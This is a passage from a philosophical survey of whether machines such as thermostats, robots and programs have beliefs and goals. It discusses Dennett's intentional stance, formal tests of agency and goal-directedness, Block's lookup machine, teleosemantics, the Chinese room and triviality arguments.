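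Dennett used the Game of Life, the grid world in which McCarthy placed his robots, to extend the argument from dots to beliefs. A configuration of about 10¹³ cells could work as a computer that plays chess against itself. Anyone who knows this world's one rule is in the position of a Martian physicist, able to predict every cell exactly because nothing is hidden. But doing so means updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of generations. Someone who recognises the chess player can predict the outcome by working out White's best move, though the prediction may be wrong if the program plays badly.

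The saving shows that the chess description captures a real pattern. Stripes are real patterns too, so a pattern of belief must also have a short description in terms of beliefs, desires and rational choice. Dennett didn't say how much shorter that description must be. He also accepted that two such descriptions could do equally well. In his example, Brown and Jones interpret the same woman differently, and each expects some errors. They sometimes bet against each other on what she will do, even in important matters, and each wins some of the bets. If neither can improve his interpretation by studying his losses, Dennett thought no deeper fact would make one of them right.

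### Popular ascriptions and excess beliefs

People readily talk about robots as if they had minds, but that doesn't settle whether robots have beliefs. Many people think they see astrology's patterns in events, yet Dennett pointed out that nobody has got rich by betting on those patterns, only by selling them. Similarly, people might call a robot curious because it has large eyes and a friendly voice, even if that description doesn't help them predict anything it does. They might refuse to call a plain metal box curious, even if its movements are easiest to predict from its goals.

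A study that records only how people describe a robot is evidence about the people. To bear on adequacy, it would have to compare predictions. The experimenter could ask some participants to treat the robot as wanting the can and others to treat it as following fixed rules, then see which group better predicts its next turn. The result would apply to that robot over that range of behaviour, and accurate predictions in the first five minutes wouldn't guarantee much about later ones.

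Even a stance that predicts well may ascribe too many beliefs. The philosopher Mark Jago has objected that the intentional stance does this to bounded reasoners, which have limited time and memory. Dennett's predictor starts by assuming that a system believes everything its beliefs imply, and revises downwards when necessary. Suppose the robot stores a map and a list of locked doors. Together they imply that the only way to the can is through the kitchen, but the robot would need an hour to work this out. The predictor immediately credits the robot with this belief and expects it to head for the kitchen, but the robot sets off down the wrong corridor.

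Dennett anticipated part of Jago's objection by saying that the predictor needs the system to reach only the implications relevant to its situation. But the kitchen route is relevant, and the robot still missed it. The predictor can stop attributing the belief after seeing the mistake. To leave it out in advance, she has to know how the robot searches its map, which means using the design stance. The robot may still be a believer, since the intentional stance may predict most of what it does, but the objection makes that stance less trustworthy as a guide to which beliefs the robot has.

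### Agents against devices

Dennett offered no way to calculate how much an intentional description helps. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, supplied one by comparing two families of models. A *device* model gives a system's outputs directly as a function of its inputs. An *agent* model gives the system a goal and derives its outputs from what would best achieve that goal, usually with some rate of error. The observer assigns each family a prior probability of one half, then applies Bayes' theorem:

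*P(agent | outputs) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)*

Here *M_g* is the average probability of the system's actual outputs under the agent models, weighted by the models' priors, and *M_d* is the same average for the device models. Averaging prevents a family from scoring higher merely because it contains so many models that one was bound to fit.

Evidence can accumulate quickly. In an invented case, a robot makes ten moves, each with two possible outcomes. The only agent model gave every actual move a probability of 0.9, and the only device model gave each one 0.5. The odds in favour of the agent description are (0.9 / 0.5)¹⁰, or about 357 to 1.

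We can now add a second device model, a long list of rules that also gave each move a probability of 0.9, and assign it a thousandth of the device family's prior weight. The odds fall to about 263 to 1. If the robot carries on in the same way, the odds will rise towards 1,000 to 1 but never pass it, because the agent model and the list of rules predict equally well and differ only in prior weight.

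The result therefore depends heavily on the priors. Orseau and colleagues suggested giving more weight to models with shorter descriptions. This favours an agent description of the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. The network only reacts to the current position, but a list of its numerical settings would be enormous, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as short as the goal of keeping the room near the set temperature.

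However, description length alone can give an agent description only a limited advantage. A device description can include a general program for turning goals into actions, so it never has to be longer than the agent description by more than the length of that program. Also penalising long computations discourages this. But that penalty doesn't count the planning in agent models, so almost everything might then look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues proposed an extra penalty on goals to counter this.

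They tested a simpler version on a triangle that moves around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenters chose its path. In their device models, the triangle's moves depended only on what it was facing and which way it had last moved, which still allows for about 10¹⁴ different rules. In their agent models, the triangle was trying to reach one of the balloons. The table gives approximate odds based on their results.

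| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | Over 30 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The inefficient trip was better evidence of a goal than the direct one. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so a simple reactive rule was unlikely to lead there even by a roundabout route.

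In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned back towards a different one. When the agent models had to keep the same goal throughout, the device description was better by about a trillion to 1. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change occasionally, the agent description of the same path was better by about 700 trillion to 1.

Another weakness of the formula is that it divides all the probability between agents and devices, so the observer favors one description even when both are useless. For the random walk, both families' predictions were slightly worse than giving each of the four directions a probability of one quarter.

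### Would it act differently?

It may not be possible to tell why a system behaves as it does from a record of its behaviour. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, gave the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. An observer who considers only actual behaviour could mistake the rock for an agent, because its size is optimal for stopping the water. They also noted that comparing description lengths is little use when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, because every possible rule is already short.

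Kenton and colleagues instead count a system as an agent if it would change its policy in a situation where its actions had different effects. A firm would probably charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, but the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

In their simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it meant to with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.3. An experimenter now puts the cheese mostly on the left and lets the mouse find this out over many trials. A mouse that is after the cheese will start going left. It will do the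 same if she leaves the cheese mostly on the right and changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips. If she makes both changes, it should go right again.

She can also find out which outcome the mouse values for its own sake. If she arranges for the mouse to get cheese equally often wherever it ends up, and it then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues turned experiments of this kind into an algorithm and proved that it correctly identifies a system's decisions and the outcomes they serve. The proof assumes, among other things, that agents choose optimally after every change and that the experimenter can set each of the other causal relationships as she likes, conditions that few real experiments come close to meeting.

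The thermostat fails the test. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold. But designers who knew about the altered heater would have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent, but the thermostat alone does not. They say much the same about reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy by trial and reward. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but most policies stay fixed once training ends.

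This account plausibly explains where simple machines get their purposes, and it agrees with Brafman and Tennenholtz's assumption that a machine acts for its designer. It answers the adequacy question less well. McCarthy wanted to know whether the thermostat on his wall had mistaken beliefs about the temperature, and the flexibility of its designers doesn't help answer that.

The result also depends on where the observer separates learning from acting. Suppose someone swaps the robot's left and right motors. The robot goes a few metres in the wrong direction, detects the error and reverses its commands. If a policy covers every possible history of inputs, the robot's policy hasn't changed, because it already specified what to do in this case. If the first few metres count as a trial and everything afterwards as the decision, the robot has adapted. In the mouse example, learning is likewise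 confined to earlier trials.

The system must also be able to detect the change. A person who doesn't know the heater was altered will press the wrong button too. So a system that fails to adapt may have no goal, or it may only lack information. To tell which, the experimenter needs some idea of what the system can perceive and learn.

The number of agents can also depend on how much detail a system is described in. In one common form of reinforcement learning, an actor chooses actions using a critic's predictions of their rewards. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm identifies two agents in this system, an actor that follows the predictions and a critic that aims to make them accurate. They also accept a coarser description, which leaves out the critic's variables and contains one agent that pursues reward.

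*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) uses their criterion outside causal modelling, as the basis for its definition of "functional agency". It also notes that the conditions for agency in AI are generally much looser than those applied to humans, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring that an agent in this sense has beliefs.

### Goal-directedness as a matter of degree

The causal test sorts systems into agents and non-agents. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted a graded measure, and went back to Dennett's idea that mental states are worth ascribing when they help with prediction. Their measure is *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. For a system with policy *π* and a known utility function, it is

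*MEG(π) = max E[ Σ ( log q(d | s) − log (1/n) ) ]*

The sum is over the system's decisions. At each one, *d* is the action it takes, *s* is the information it has and *n* is the number of actions available. *E* is the average over what the system actually does. The maximum is over a set of model policies *q*, with one or more for each level of expected utility that the system could attain, from the lowest to the highest. Each *q* is as random as possible while still reaching its level. MEG is how much better the best of these models predicts the system's actions than random guessing does.

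Take a mouse that can see whether the cheese is to its left or right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The best model also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and its average log probability is −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. Over ten such choices, the perfect mouse would provide odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of the goal over random movement, while the other would typically provide about 7 to 1. (A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is just as predictable from the same utility function.)

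If the observer doesn't know the goal, she calculates MEG for every utility function in a chosen set and takes the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues showed how much the choice of set matters in a small grid world, where a simulated agent had to reach a goal area without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the goal area, the score for the official goal fell, because reaching it became easier and so provided less evidence that the agent was trying to. The score stayed high when they searched over many utility functions, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed towards them.

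The measure becomes trivial if the set of utility functions is permissive enough to include ones that reward the system's own actions. Every deterministic policy then gets the maximum score, because the observer can always say that the system wanted to do exactly what it did. She can prevent this by considering only effects on the system's surroundings, but if she leaves out the variable the system cares about, the score may be far too low.

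The title of *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) expresses a natural suspicion that goal-directedness depends on the observer. Dennett's reply to Nozick partly accepts this. The observer chooses which goals to consider, but the score for those goals is objective. Two observers who choose different sets of goals can therefore both be right about their scores without either having discovered how goal-directed the system is in general. MacDermott and colleagues accept this and interpret MEG as measuring the evidence of goal-directedness that a given set of variables provides, so a low score may mean only that the observer considered the wrong variables.

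### Where the tests disagree

The tests give different results for the thermostat. It should score well on MEG if the observer considers goals about room temperature, though MacDermott and colleagues don't discuss this case.

| Test | What the observer needs | Result for a thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Agents against devices | A record of inputs and outputs, a model of the environment, and priors over goals and rules | Borderline |
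| MEG | A way to try out other policies in the environment, and a set of possible goals | Goal-directed |
| Causal test | Experiments that change what the system's actions do, and a chance for it to learn of the changes | Not an agent without its designers |

The results differ because each method makes a different comparison, not because any observer is mistaken about how the thermostat works. An observer who uses MEG compares the goal of a comfortable room with random switching, and the goal predicts the thermostat far better. Orseau and colleagues compare the goal with a simple reactive rule, which predicts the thermostat equally well. Kenton and colleagues compare the thermostat's behavior with how it would behave in a world where heaters cool.

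The causal test can also detect goals that the others would miss. A single move towards the cheese favours the goal over chance by at most 2 to 1, but if the mouse changes its habits when the cheese is moved, that is strong evidence of the goal. Dennett might not see this as a rival approach, since he argued in *Real Patterns* that anyone who finds a predictive pattern in terms of belief has found a causal power, which experiments can confirm. For example, a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because more people there can read it, and changing the lettering affects the crowd less than changing the meaning. But a stance can predict well for years without anyone making the changes that would show its success to be accidental. MacDermott and colleagues concede that a spurious goal may predict a system well in familiar conditions and fail in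 new ones, and suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish spurious goals from real ones.

All three tests are better at finding goals than beliefs. Suppose the robot heads for a place where the can used to be. If the observer judges it by the can's real position, it will seem incompetent or aimless. She can recognise that it has a false belief only if her models allow it to have a false map. But with enough false maps to choose from, she could also explain the path of a machine that turns at every wall. To conclude that this machine has no map, she would need some reason beyond the fit with its behaviour.

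## The case that belief needs the right inner structure or origin

Many philosophers think an observer has to look inside a machine, or find out how it came to be as it is, before she can ascribe any beliefs to it. They argue against *interpretationism*, the view that to have beliefs is to be interpretable, in the right way, as having them. McCarthy, Lewis and Dennett all proposed versions of this view.

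### A machine that looks up its answers

Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that could pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. People can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour. A large team of programmers goes through these strings and stores only those in which every second sentence is a sensible reply to what came before. When the judge types a sentence, the machine picks at random a stored string that begins with it and prints that string's second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the strings that begin with all three sentences so far and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

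Block's machine would reply sensibly to anything, yet he thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". By intelligence he meant the possession of thought or reason, so if he is right, the machine presumably has no beliefs either. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. But his argument doesn't depend on this borrowing, since he held that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, because its processing would still be of the most elementary kind.

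The trick also works for robots. If a robot's camera takes pictures with finitely many dots, only finitely many sequences of pictures can arrive in an hour, and programmers could in principle store a sensible movement for each sequence. Brafman and Tennenholtz's grounding methods can't distinguish this robot from one that computes its moves, because a protocol is a kind of lookup table. Virgo and colleagues' consistency condition concerns internal states, but it doesn't distinguish the two robots either, because the lookup robot's state amounts to a record of everything it has received. An observer can choose any model and assign to each record the belief that Bayes' theorem yields.

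Block claimed only that at least one way of producing intelligent behaviour does not make a system intelligent. He did not conclude that thinking requires human processing, and he thought it would be crude chauvinism to deny intelligence to imagined Martians who behave like us but have very different psychological mechanisms.

One objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. Block supposed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's test contains 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Storing only one reply to each of the judge's remarks would still leave 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations if the judge made 50 remarks. Block answered that his machine need only be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

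The numbers matter when judging an actual machine. A machine that copes with long and varied questioning can't be doing so by lookup alone, so its success is evidence of some other kind of processing. Short or casual tests provide weaker evidence. Block noted that people get bored, misread questions and ramble, and suggested that a modest set of stored conversations and some verbal tricks might do as well as most people.

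Dennett proposed adding a condition on how the machine produces its replies. It must avoid an exponential explosion, in which each further step multiplies the resources needed, as each further sentence multiplies the number of strings by 10¹⁵. Block replied that this concedes his point, since the criterion now depends partly on internal processing. He also thought the condition was too weak if a machine only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, because a version of his machine might qualify, and too strong if a machine has to avoid the explosion altogether, because people might not qualify. He then described a computer that simulates a person by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body. The resources it needs might not grow exponentially as the conversation continues, but Block thought it was arguably unintelligent too. He admitted that he had only sketched this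 argument.

Dennett's concession is fatal to behaviourism, which defines intelligence by what a system does or could do. It is a much smaller problem for interpretationism, which allows the interpreter to look inside the system. *Behaviorism and psychologism* makes a bolder reply, that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its processing, shows its lack of intelligence. If so, the original criterion needs no amendment. But Block stipulated that the machine's replies are always sensible, so the fault would have to lie elsewhere, perhaps in its inability to continue after its strings run out. Block answered that people can't converse forever either.

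### Beliefs as inner representations

Block described processing that isn't enough for thought but didn't say what would be. One answer is *representationalism*, the view that to have beliefs is to have inner representations that play the right role. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes an influential version that the philosopher Jerry Fodor gave in 1987. According to Fodor, a psychological theory posits beliefs and desires if and only if it posits states that meet three conditions. The states must be able to be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied; they must have causal powers; and the generalisations of common-sense psychology must be largely true of them.

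Suppose the robot's memory contains one symbol that means the can is at B and another that means B is in the kitchen. Together they cause the robot to store a third, which means the can is in the kitchen. If the robot also has a symbol for the goal of reaching the can, these symbols together cause its wheels to turn towards the kitchen. On Fodor's view, the first symbol is a belief because of this role in inference and action. A file called "beliefs" that no routine reads has no such role, so it fails the second condition.

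This view makes it easy to see how beliefs could cause actions. If a man goes to the fridge because he is thirsty and believes there is a drink in it, his belief seems to be part of the cause. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the view that reasons cause actions was dominant at the start of the 21st century, although followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein and Elizabeth Anscombe had held that reasons make sense of an action without causing it. A stored symbol can cause a robot's wheels to move, but it is less clear how the mere fact that someone could interpret the robot in a certain way could do so.

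Representationalism also applies naturally to Jago's bounded reasoners. On this view, the robot that set off down the wrong corridor didn't yet believe that it must go through the kitchen, because it had no symbol for that conclusion.

Dennett and McCarthy challenged this view with cases in which ascribing a belief seems right although the system contains no matching sentence. Dennett reported a programmer's complaint that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could expect to chase the queen around the board, but nothing in the program expressed that thought. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy imagined telling a child that holding a candle under a thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. The child can then predict that the furnace will turn off, though the thermostat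 contains no sentence about the room.

The thermostat is the weaker case, because a representationalist can call talk of its beliefs a convenient way of speaking. The chess program is harder to dismiss because it does contain representations of pieces, squares and possible moves, and attributing the belief about the queen to it predicts its play better than listing those representations would. A representationalist could say that the early queen moves show a habit of the program's reasoning rather than a belief.

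But people also have beliefs they have never put into words, even silently. Most people believe there is no giraffe in their kitchen, though few have ever thought about it. Representationalists can allow for this by counting whatever follows easily from a stored representation as a belief. They then have to say how easily it must follow, which McCarthy left open when he asked for "sufficiently obvious" consequences.

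### Content from information and history

Fodor's first condition requires an inner state to be true or false, so something has to determine what it means. The philosophers Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan tried to explain what gives the state its meaning without relying on an interpreter.

One might say that a robot's state means whatever it reliably accompanies. If the robot enters state K whenever its camera detects a can, then K carries the information that a can is present. But if a red jar also puts the robot into K, then K reliably accompanies a can or a red jar. K therefore means "can or red jar" and is true of the jar, so the robot can never make a mistake. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*. Knowledge defined by possible worlds had the same limitation.

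*Teleological theories* solve the problem by appealing to functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* uses the pineal gland as an example. Natural selection favoured earlier glands for secreting melatonin, so secreting melatonin is the gland's function, even when the gland is too diseased to do it. Similarly, if some process selected K because it indicated cans, then K has the function of indicating cans and misrepresents the jar.

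Only some causal histories give a thing a function. The philosopher Larry Wright initially proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. But suppose a man grips an electrified pole and the current keeps him from letting go. His grip lets the current through, and this explains why he is still gripping, yet letting the current through is not the function of his grip. Wright later required the effect to be beneficial in some way, and others required a history of selection.

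Dretske and Millikan applied this idea differently. Dretske appealed to learning, in which conditioning can recruit an inner state to do a job. Millikan distinguished the *producer* of a signal from its *consumer*. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates her distinction with a monkey's alarm call. The monkey that calls is the producer, the monkeys that respond are the consumers, and the call's meaning is the condition in which their response would help them survive. If they respond by running up a tree, which helps only against leopards, the call means that there is a leopard. It can mean this even if most calls are false alarms, as long as the true ones explain why the practice survived.

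These theories aim to explain *original* intentionality, which is aboutness that doesn't derive from the aboutness of anything else. A function that depends on a designer's intentions can't explain this, because her intentions are already about something. A variable that a programmer set up to record the can's position may mean that the can is at B, but only in the way a note on the fridge might. The designer's purpose, which gave Brafman and Tennenholtz a reason to expect mental descriptions to fit, is on these theories a reason to think that the variable's meaning derives from her intentions.

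Trained machines may have a better claim to beliefs, because the selection has to be non-intentional but can be learning instead of evolution. Suppose the robot started with random connections and a training program strengthened whichever ones led it to cans. K then survived because it accompanied cans, and no programmer chose it or knew about it. A strict theorist might object that K's function still depends on the engineers' intentions, since they decided what to reward. But a dog trainer also decides what to reward, and that hardly shows that the dog's expectation of a biscuit merely derives from the trainer's intentions.

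However, training can leave the content unclear. If every can in training was red, the process may have selected K for indicating cans or for indicating red things, and the history fits both. Kingsbury observes that some teleological theories cover only very basic representations, while others are also meant to cover beliefs and desires. Philosophers also disagree about whether anyone has solved the disjunction problem. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* describes a conversation with three philosophers who thought nobody had, but the writer thought Dretske, Millikan and Fodor had made important progress.

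The best-known objection concerns a duplicate with no history. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* discusses a version in which lightning strikes a swamp and by coincidence produces an exact physical copy of a human being. The copy, Swampman, laughs if someone tickles him and talks as a person would. But neither evolution nor learning has selected any of his states for anything, so on these theories his states have no content and he believes nothing. Critics take this to refute the theories.

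Defenders can accept the result. They already hold that two physical replicas can differ in what their states refer to. They also take their theory to be about the nature of belief, and we can recognise beliefs without being experts on their nature, just as we can recognise water without knowing its chemistry. On a theory that counts learning as a suitable origin for belief, Swampman would begin to acquire beliefs once he started to learn.

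This defence is reasonable if we ascribe beliefs to explain how a creature's inner states came about, but much less convincing if we ascribe them to predict or repair the creature. Suppose an engineer copies the trained robot's memory into a second robot, and stray radiation happens to write the same memory into a third. The second robot's states descend from a history of selection, unlike the third's, but the engineer would predict and repair both robots in the same way. Block's argument doesn't support a historical condition either. If an accidental lookup machine is as unintelligent as one that programmers built, then intelligence depends on how a machine works rather than on its origin.

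### The Chinese room

Block ruled out one kind of program, but Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that running any kind of program could never be enough for intentionality. He started with programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story leaves this out. Some enthusiasts claimed that such a program literally understood the story.

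Searle imagined himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, but people outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching characters by their shapes and passing others back. Unknown to him, the batches are a story, general information about stories of that kind, and questions about the story. The characters he passes back answer the questions as well as a native speaker would. By following the rules, Searle does what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding, since he could follow any other program in the same way without understanding Chinese.

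According to the *systems reply*, Searle is only one part of a larger system that includes the rules and the paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responded by imagining that he memorises everything and does the work in his head, so that the whole system is inside him. He argued that he still wouldn't understand Chinese, and so neither would the system. McCarthy disagreed. He distinguished the man from the process the man carries out, comparing them to Mr. Hyde and Dr. Jekyll, and held that the process could understand Chinese even though the man doesn't, provided that certain other conditions for understanding are met.

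McCarthy's distinction exposes a gap in Searle's argument. A computer can simulate a second computer with an address book that the first computer's own programs can't read. The simulated computer can look up an address that those programs can't, although it exists only as a process inside the first. In the same way, Jekyll might understand something that Hyde doesn't, but the comparison doesn't show that he does. Searle complained that the only reason to believe in a second mind is that the program gives the right answers, and the two sides disagree about whether right answers are enough.

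The *robot reply* puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have causal links to hamburgers and not just to other symbols. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* connects this reply with causal theories of reference. Searle pointed out that anyone who gives this reply has already conceded that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot, where some of the characters he receives come from the camera and some of those he passes out move the robot's arms. He doesn't know this and still understands nothing.

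The robot reply doesn't require the man in the room to know what the characters mean, though. On Dretske's or Millikan's theory, a character's meaning depends on what it has the function of indicating. The man who shuffles it doesn't need to know this, just as a neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain doesn't. Searle's response therefore works only against someone who already agrees that any understanding must be the man's. Block disagreed, and thought that some systems in which little people manipulate the symbols would be intelligent if the causal relations among the systems' states mirrored those among ours.

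Searle also thought that whether something has a mind must be a fact about the thing itself. Otherwise, he wrote, an observer could treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds. He argued that attributing beliefs to McCarthy's thermostat has absurd consequences. If the piece of metal on the wall has beliefs in the same sense as our spouses and children, then so do most of the other machines in the room, and we can no longer distinguish minds from livers. He added that real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious.

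McCarthy replied that he had never meant to include telephones and light switches. He held that we should ascribe beliefs to a system only when doing so is the best way to express what somebody knows about it. He compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system just to deal with empty collections and single objects, but a number system should still include them. McCarthy's condition avoids ascribing minds to everything, but it doesn't satisfy Searle, because the best way to express somebody's knowledge depends partly on that person. Dennett's claim that patterns of belief exist whether or not anyone notices them comes closer to what Searle demanded.

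Searle held that brains produce intentionality through their physical and chemical powers, much as plants carry out photosynthesis. He allowed that other materials might have the same powers, and that Martians with brains made of different stuff might have beliefs. But he didn't say which powers matter or how to test for them. So even someone who accepts his argument that a program alone can't give a machine beliefs can't use his account to tell whether a particular machine has them.

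### Pure and supplemented interpretationism

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a distinction that the philosopher William Child drew in 1994. According to *pure interpretationism*, a system has certain beliefs if it can be interpreted as having them. According to *supplemented interpretationism*, certain background conditions must also hold. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini place Dennett in the second group because he requires that a mental description explain a system better than a physical description or one based on its design.

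Block's argument is easy to turn into another such condition. One can say that a system has the beliefs the best interpretation gives it, provided it doesn't produce its behaviour by looking up stored responses. This changes which systems qualify, but interpretation still determines what each one believes.

A condition about history could work in the same way if it only required that learning or selection had shaped the system. But Dretske and Millikan also wanted history to determine what a state means, and that meaning can conflict with the best interpretation of the system's behaviour. Suppose that training selected K for indicating red things, while the best interpretation of the robot's present behaviour is that it believes there is a can ahead. An interpreter who defers to the history no longer treats the best interpretation as what makes an ascription right.

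Child also distinguishes two versions of interpretationism. *Constitutive* interpretationism holds that having beliefs consists in being suitably interpretable, while the *non-constitutive* version holds only that the two always go together. Fodor has to reject the constitutive version because he thinks beliefs consist in inner representations. He could accept the non-constitutive version if every suitably interpretable system also turned out to have such representations. Researchers can investigate by experiment whether an actual machine, such as a neural network, has them.

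Searle's argument can't usefully supplement McCarthy's criteria. One could add the condition that the system must have the causal powers of a brain, but that condition alone would determine whether the system had beliefs, regardless of how well anyone could interpret it. McCarthy's criteria would then be at most a guide to where beliefs are likely to be found. Searle gave behaviour much the same role when he said that we would find it irresistible to ascribe intentionality to a robot that behaved just like a person, until we learned that it was running a program.

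## Whether every system qualifies, and whether its beliefs are unique

Interpretationism faces two objections. If a system has beliefs whenever someone can interpret it as having them, then perhaps everything has beliefs. And if several conflicting interpretations fit the same system, nothing seems to determine which one describes its beliefs correctly. Mathematical results support both objections, but each result depends heavily on what the observer can vary.

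### An attribution for every system

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, imagine a theorist studying a robot that someone else designed for a purpose she may not know. She knows its policy, which gives the probabilities of its next action after every possible history, and she ignores its internal workings. She wants to know whether the robot acts as if it were pursuing a goal.

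To attribute beliefs and a goal to the robot, she describes an imaginary environment that receives the robot's actions and returns sensor readings. At each step the environment also produces a signal meaning either "success" or "nothing", which the robot never receives. The goal she attributes to the robot is to maximise the probability that success occurs at least once. McGregor and colleagues call this kind of environment a *teleo-environment*. The attribution is permissible if the robot's policy is optimal for the teleo-environment, meaning that no other policy has a higher probability of success. The teleo-environment represents both what the robot believes about the world and what it wants, and may be quite unlike the robot's actual surroundings.

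Every system has at least one permissible attribution, because the theorist can always describe an environment where success never occurs, whatever the system does. Every policy then has a success probability of zero, so every policy is optimal. For the robot that looks for a can, the theorist could describe an area with a can at A or B, where success occurs when the robot reaches the can. But she could also describe an environment where success never occurs. On this second attribution, the robot believes its situation is hopeless and acts as it does because nothing else would be better. The same attribution fits a thermostat, a stone, or a machine that acts at random.

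An attribution that fits every policy doesn't predict anything. The theorist might therefore look for an environment in which the robot's policy is the only optimal one. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves that such an environment exists if and only if the policy is deterministic, meaning that no action is left to chance.

A random policy can't be the only optimal one. Suppose the robot tosses a coin at a fork in the path. Its probability of success is the average of the probabilities for a robot that always goes left and one that always goes right, so at least one of those two must do as well as the robot that tosses the coin.

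For the other half of the proof, McGregor and colleagues construct an environment that tests whether the robot follows a given deterministic policy. At each step, the environment sends a random sensor reading and, if the robot has always followed the policy, produces success with probability 3/4. Once the robot deviates, success is permanently impossible.

A robot that always follows the policy is certain to succeed eventually. One that departs from it at the first step gets only one chance, so it fails with probability 1/4. One that departs at the tenth step gets ten chances and fails with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. Even this small risk makes the robot's policy worse than the prescribed one. The sensor readings are random so that every situation can arise, and a robot that would depart from the policy in any of them risks failure.

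A machine that turns at every wall therefore qualifies as easily as one that searches for cans. Each can be described as believing that it has no hope of success unless it does exactly what it does. Dennett ascribed a similar state of mind to his lectern, and the theorem extends this kind of description to every deterministic system. McGregor and colleagues call the theorem "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", because one might have expected systems that act optimally for some goal to behave distinctively. They present it as a challenge for methods like the one in *Agents and Devices*, which try to tell agents from non-agents by their behaviour.

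Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that some policies fit no beliefs, but the two results don't conflict, because their observer had to work with a given utility function, whereas this theorist invents the goal and the environment together. MacDermott and colleagues avoided a similar triviality by excluding goals that reward a system's own actions. That restriction wouldn't help here, because success is an event in the robot's imagined surroundings. The robot need not value its actions for their own sake, since it supposedly believes that any others would prevent success.

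### Putnam's rock

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made an earlier triviality argument about computation in 1988. He argued that every ordinary physical system, even a rock, implements every *finite automaton*, a machine with finitely many states and rules for moving between them. If implementing the right automaton were enough to have a mind, rocks would have minds.

The argument relies on the fact that a rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice. If the rock's states at four successive moments are *s₁*, *s₂*, *s₃* and *s₄*, and an automaton alternates between states P and Q, we can define P as "*s₁* or *s₃*" and Q as "*s₂* or *s₄*". The rock then goes through P, Q, P and Q, just as the automaton should. We could match any other sequence by grouping the rock's states differently.

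Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam's argument fails because Putnam neglects what implementation requires. According to *Computation, implementation, cognition*, he held that a system's transitions must be reliable and support counterfactuals, and that its causal structure must mirror all the automaton's possible transitions. Putnam's rock matches only a single run. Suppose the automaton's rules also include a transition from P to a third state, R, when it receives a certain signal. The grouping of *s₁* to *s₄* gives us no reason to think the rock would have entered R if it had received the signal.

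Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended a weaker version of Putnam's claim. He argued that, over a finite period, every open physical system implements the particular sequence of states an automaton goes through when it runs a given program on a given input. He was mainly concerned with feelings and visual experiences, and concluded that they can't be explained functionally. Counterfactuals are harder to set aside for belief, because we often ascribe beliefs to say what a system would do in different circumstances.

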